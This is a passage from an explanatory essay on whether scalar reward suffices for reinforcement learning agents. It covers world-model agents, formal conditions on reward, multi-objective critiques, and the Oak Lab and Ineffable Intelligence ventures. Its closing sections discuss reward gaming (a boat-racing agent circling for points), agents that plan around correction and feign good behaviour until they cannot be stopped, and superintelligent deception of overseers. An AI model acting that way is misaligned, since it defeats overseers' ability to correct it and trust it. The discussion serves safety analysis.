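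EfficientZero (2021) trained MuZero's model to predict the network's own summary of the next screen, which added a training target based on observation. After two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the human testers had, its median score on 26 Atari games was 109% of theirs. EfficientZero also made two other changes, so this result can't all be attributed to prediction. MuZero's final scores were far higher, but EfficientZero largely answers LeCun's complaint that a reward-trained system needed 83 hours to play as well as a person.

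DreamerV3 (2023) provides a more direct comparison. Danijar Hafner and colleagues built it to learn a world model from images and practise inside that model. It became the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. They also tested versions in which some training signals could not shape the network's internal picture of its world. Performance fell much more when they blocked the signal that came from reconstructing observations than when they blocked the signals that came from predicting rewards and values.

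In the Sequoia interview, Sutton nevertheless says that the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it. He contrasts this with Go and mathematics, where researchers already know what each move or proof step does. Javed then narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself, which is easier to defend. MuZero and Dreamer predict the world one short step at a time, whereas a person planning a trip to another city thinks about taking a plane, not about each footstep.

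### Can one number express any goal?

Even an agent with unlimited time and a perfect world model needs a reward that represents the right goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward based only on the latest observation and action can represent a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

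| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are either ranked or equally good | Justice and mercy, for someone who can't compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order | The highest income within a limit on average energy use |
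| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, at any cost |
| Temporal indifference | An earlier event can shrink the difference between two futures by a fixed factor but can't reverse it | Variety |

The first four conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function, a number for each history whose average ranks all the gambles. A designer could then pay the agent the change in utility after each step, but working that out might require a perfect memory of everything that had happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. If an event *t* comes before a history *h*, it gives:

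u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The reward *r* and the discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1, depend only on *t*.

Suppose a diner choosing between pasta and rice wants a different meal at dinner than at lunch. In the formula, lunch adds the same amount to the value of either dinner and multiplies the difference between them by γ. Since γ can't be negative, lunch can't reverse which dinner has the higher value, so no reward of this kind expresses the diner's goal. A reward can express it if it also depends on a memory of lunch. An agent that wants a steady total has a similar problem. If chance has just given it 0 or 1, it should now choose the other, so it needs to remember which it got.

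Memory doesn't help when the goal includes a limit on an average. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize its earnings while keeping average energy use within a budget. Plan A earns £10 and uses exactly the budget. Plan B earns £30 but goes one unit over, so the firm prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and saves one unit. Tossing a coin between B and C meets the budget on average and earns an average of £15, while tossing a coin between A and C earns an average of only £5. The firm therefore prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss that includes B to the one that includes A. No scalar reward can reproduce these preferences, because if A has a higher expected reward than B, an equal mix of A and C also has a higher expected reward than an equal mix of B and C.

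Vamplew and colleagues raise a related objection about conflicting goals. The 2021 hypothesis relies on weighted sums to combine several goals in one reward. Suppose a household robot has three options. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, the second scores 0 for cleanliness and 10 for quiet, and the third scores 4 for both. With any weights that add up to one, the third option scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. A weighted sum therefore never selects the balanced option, even if the household would much prefer it.

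This problem comes more from weighted sums than from using a single number. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores is also a scalar, and it selects the balanced option. Strict priorities are harder to capture, because a goal that lets no time saving justify any extra risk of a crash breaks the continuity condition. Giving safety a very heavy weight comes close to this goal, but the agent would still accept a small enough risk for a large enough time saving.

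*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) questions whether reward maximisation should be the main principle. Precup also co-wrote the 2021 hypothesis. The usual theory assumes that an agent's description of its situation includes everything from the past that matters for the future. Deep networks have to construct that description themselves and may never make it complete. The paper argues that such agents also need a drive for coherence, meaning a good fit between agent and environment. It proposes rewards that are complex numbers, with the imaginary part representing coherence. A complex number consists of two ordinary numbers, so this reward would no longer be a scalar.

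All these objections concern what a reward can express, and giving the agent more rewards of the same kind wouldn't answer them. The results of Bowling and colleagues largely support the reward hypothesis for goals that don't involve strict priorities or limits on averages. They also give an efficient method for constructing the reward from a person's preferences, but that person must first have consistent preferences over every possible history, which is a demanding condition.

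### What one number fails to teach

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent learns less from a single reward than from its separate parts. If the household robot receives a total of 8, it can't tell whether it earned 6 for cleanliness and 2 for quiet or the reverse. With separate scores, it can learn about both even while the household cares about only one. If a baby arrives and quiet becomes the priority, the robot can then change its behaviour almost at once. A robot that has received only totals has to learn the new priorities from new rewards.

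Sometimes one reward can't teach two decisions. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of designing a songbird that can judge its own singing. Rewarding better songs teaches the bird to sing, but the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food. If the same reward guides that decision, a bird that sings badly gets the least reward for practising, even though it needs the most practice. Separate signals for singing and for managing time would remove the conflict.

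Animals seem to have many internal rewards. Vamplew and colleagues point to hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, which matter over different timescales: an animal must respond to pain immediately but can wait to eat. They also describe taste as an early signal of a benefit that arrives much later. An animal that had to learn its diet from survival alone would get very little feedback, and most of it would come too late.

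They accept that an agent with one external reward could in principle develop internal signals like these, as evolution did. They also accept that scalar reward could be enough for abilities such as imitation. They argue for separate rewards mainly on practical grounds, since designers who know which goals matter can supply the signals directly.

### The era of experience, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

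According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, the position paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* divides recent AI into three eras: simulation, with systems such as AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience, which began in 2024 with DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practising with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

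AlphaProof did not learn from reward alone. It started from a pretrained language model, the kind of head start that makes reward training so effective. Like AlphaZero, it also worked in an environment with exact rules, since Lean shows precisely what each proof step achieves. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over long periods from the physical and social world, where nobody can write down the rules.

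Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed investment ever. Four of the six new co-founders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. The company confirmed the hires in September but declined to comment further, so the public evidence for its approach is largely its founders' earlier work.

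In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Silver, Junhyuk Oh (who now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable) and colleagues had a computer discover its own learning rule. An outer process adjusted the rule so that a population of agents earned more reward. The agents learned from detailed prediction targets that the rule generated, so they did not have to learn everything directly from reward.

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants an agent that keeps learning while in use on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In the Sequoia interview, Javed concedes that this is impossible today for the trillion-parameter model they have in mind, because storing the parameters alone would probably take more than 20 watts.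 Sutton expects computers to become about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so the design would need to run on 2,000 watts now to reach 20 watts by then.

The lab's design, OaK, stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a learned routine with a stopping point, such as fetching a cup. Suppose a robot's only reward is for delivering coffee. An OaK agent would go through these steps:

1. It notices a feature of its experience that seems useful, such as having a cup in its hand.
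2. It sets itself the subproblem of bringing that feature about without giving up too much of its ordinary reward.
3. It practises until it has an option that solves the subproblem.
4. It learns to predict where the option leads, how long it takes and what reward it collects on the way.
5. It uses these predictions to plan in large steps, and looks for new features to build on.

The robot learns from each attempt to pick up a cup, even if it delivers no coffee for weeks. As with the floor plan, the extra information comes from observation, because the robot can see whether it is holding the cup. Including the ordinary reward in the subproblem discourages the robot from breaking other dishes to get the cup.

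Parts of this design already exist. Sutton and colleagues published the method for setting subproblems in 2022. In small grid worlds, options that took reward into account were more useful for planning than options that took the shortest route to a landmark. Continual backpropagation, covered earlier, has also been published. The 12-step Alberta Plan of 2022 sets out how the parts should fit together.

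The whole agent is still a plan, and Sutton says in the interview that he and Javed have "a vision and inklings" for it. Finding useful features may be the hardest step. Javed compares such features to the private vocabulary that elite athletes develop for movements other people never notice. Designers cannot list the features in advance, because the right ones depend on the world the agent lives in. Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks will keep the large labs from following.

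### Where would the agent's aims come from?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents of this kind could become extremely capable, but he objects that nobody knows how to give them the aims their makers intend.

Learning from observation doesn't solve this problem. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent sees Ahmed join a queue and get an ice cream. The agent learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and perhaps that Ahmed likes it, but this doesn't make the agent want ice cream or care whether Ahmed gets any. An agent could understand people's wishes perfectly and still use them only as information for planning.

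Language models are different because pretraining directly teaches them to produce the kinds of behaviour they observe. A model that learns to predict a kind reply also learns to write one. An agent trained mainly by reward doesn't acquire behaviour this way, so its aims depend on the reward function and on what the agent learns from it. The robot in the 100-room building needed only 6.6 bits to identify its goal, but nobody has written "be good to people" as a formula that a computer can evaluate.

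Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* describes their proposal as a two-level process. At the lower level, a reward function selects and combines measurements from the world, and at the upper level, human feedback adjusts that function to match what people want. A little feedback could then direct a lot of independent learning. For a user who asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and change if the user is unhappy with the results.

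They also argue that people could correct a bad reward in time. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its reward could be changed in response to signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes replies that adjusting the mixture can't help if every available mixture is dangerous. A powerful agent rewarded for its user's heart rate and step count might force the user to exercise all day. Even if the reward could combine 100 such measurements, human feedback would only choose between bad options if a sufficiently capable agent would do something terrible to maximise whichever combination it was given. The blog post's more basic objection is that the paper doesn't explain how the system would decide which observations should count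 as rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict.

Correction also becomes less reliable as agents get better at planning. Today, if a boat-racing agent goes round in circles for points, its developers notice and change the reward. But an agent that can foresee the change will plan around it, and might behave well until nobody could stop it. Success in correcting today's agents is therefore weak evidence that correction will keep working.

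Byrnes goes further and says that if such an agent seemed kind, it would almost certainly be pretending, unless someone had invented new techniques. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, since no such agent exists to test. His claim also applies less well to systems like AlphaProof, which start from a pretrained model and may keep some of the human habits they learned there. But it is hard to dispute his narrower point that nobody has published a reward function that would reliably make a highly capable agent care about people. Byrnes says he has no solution either, but he thinks one probably exists, because human brains also learn from built-in rewards and many people turn out kind. Scientists don't yet know which of those rewards are responsible for that kindness.

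Vamplew and colleagues suggest keeping an agent's objectives separate as a partial safeguard. Such an agent can show its overseers what it is trading off, and can hand over a decision when it meets an unfamiliar conflict between objectives. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, for example, a system that has never weighed an animal's safety against production could call a person or shut down. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might be willing and able to deceive its overseers.
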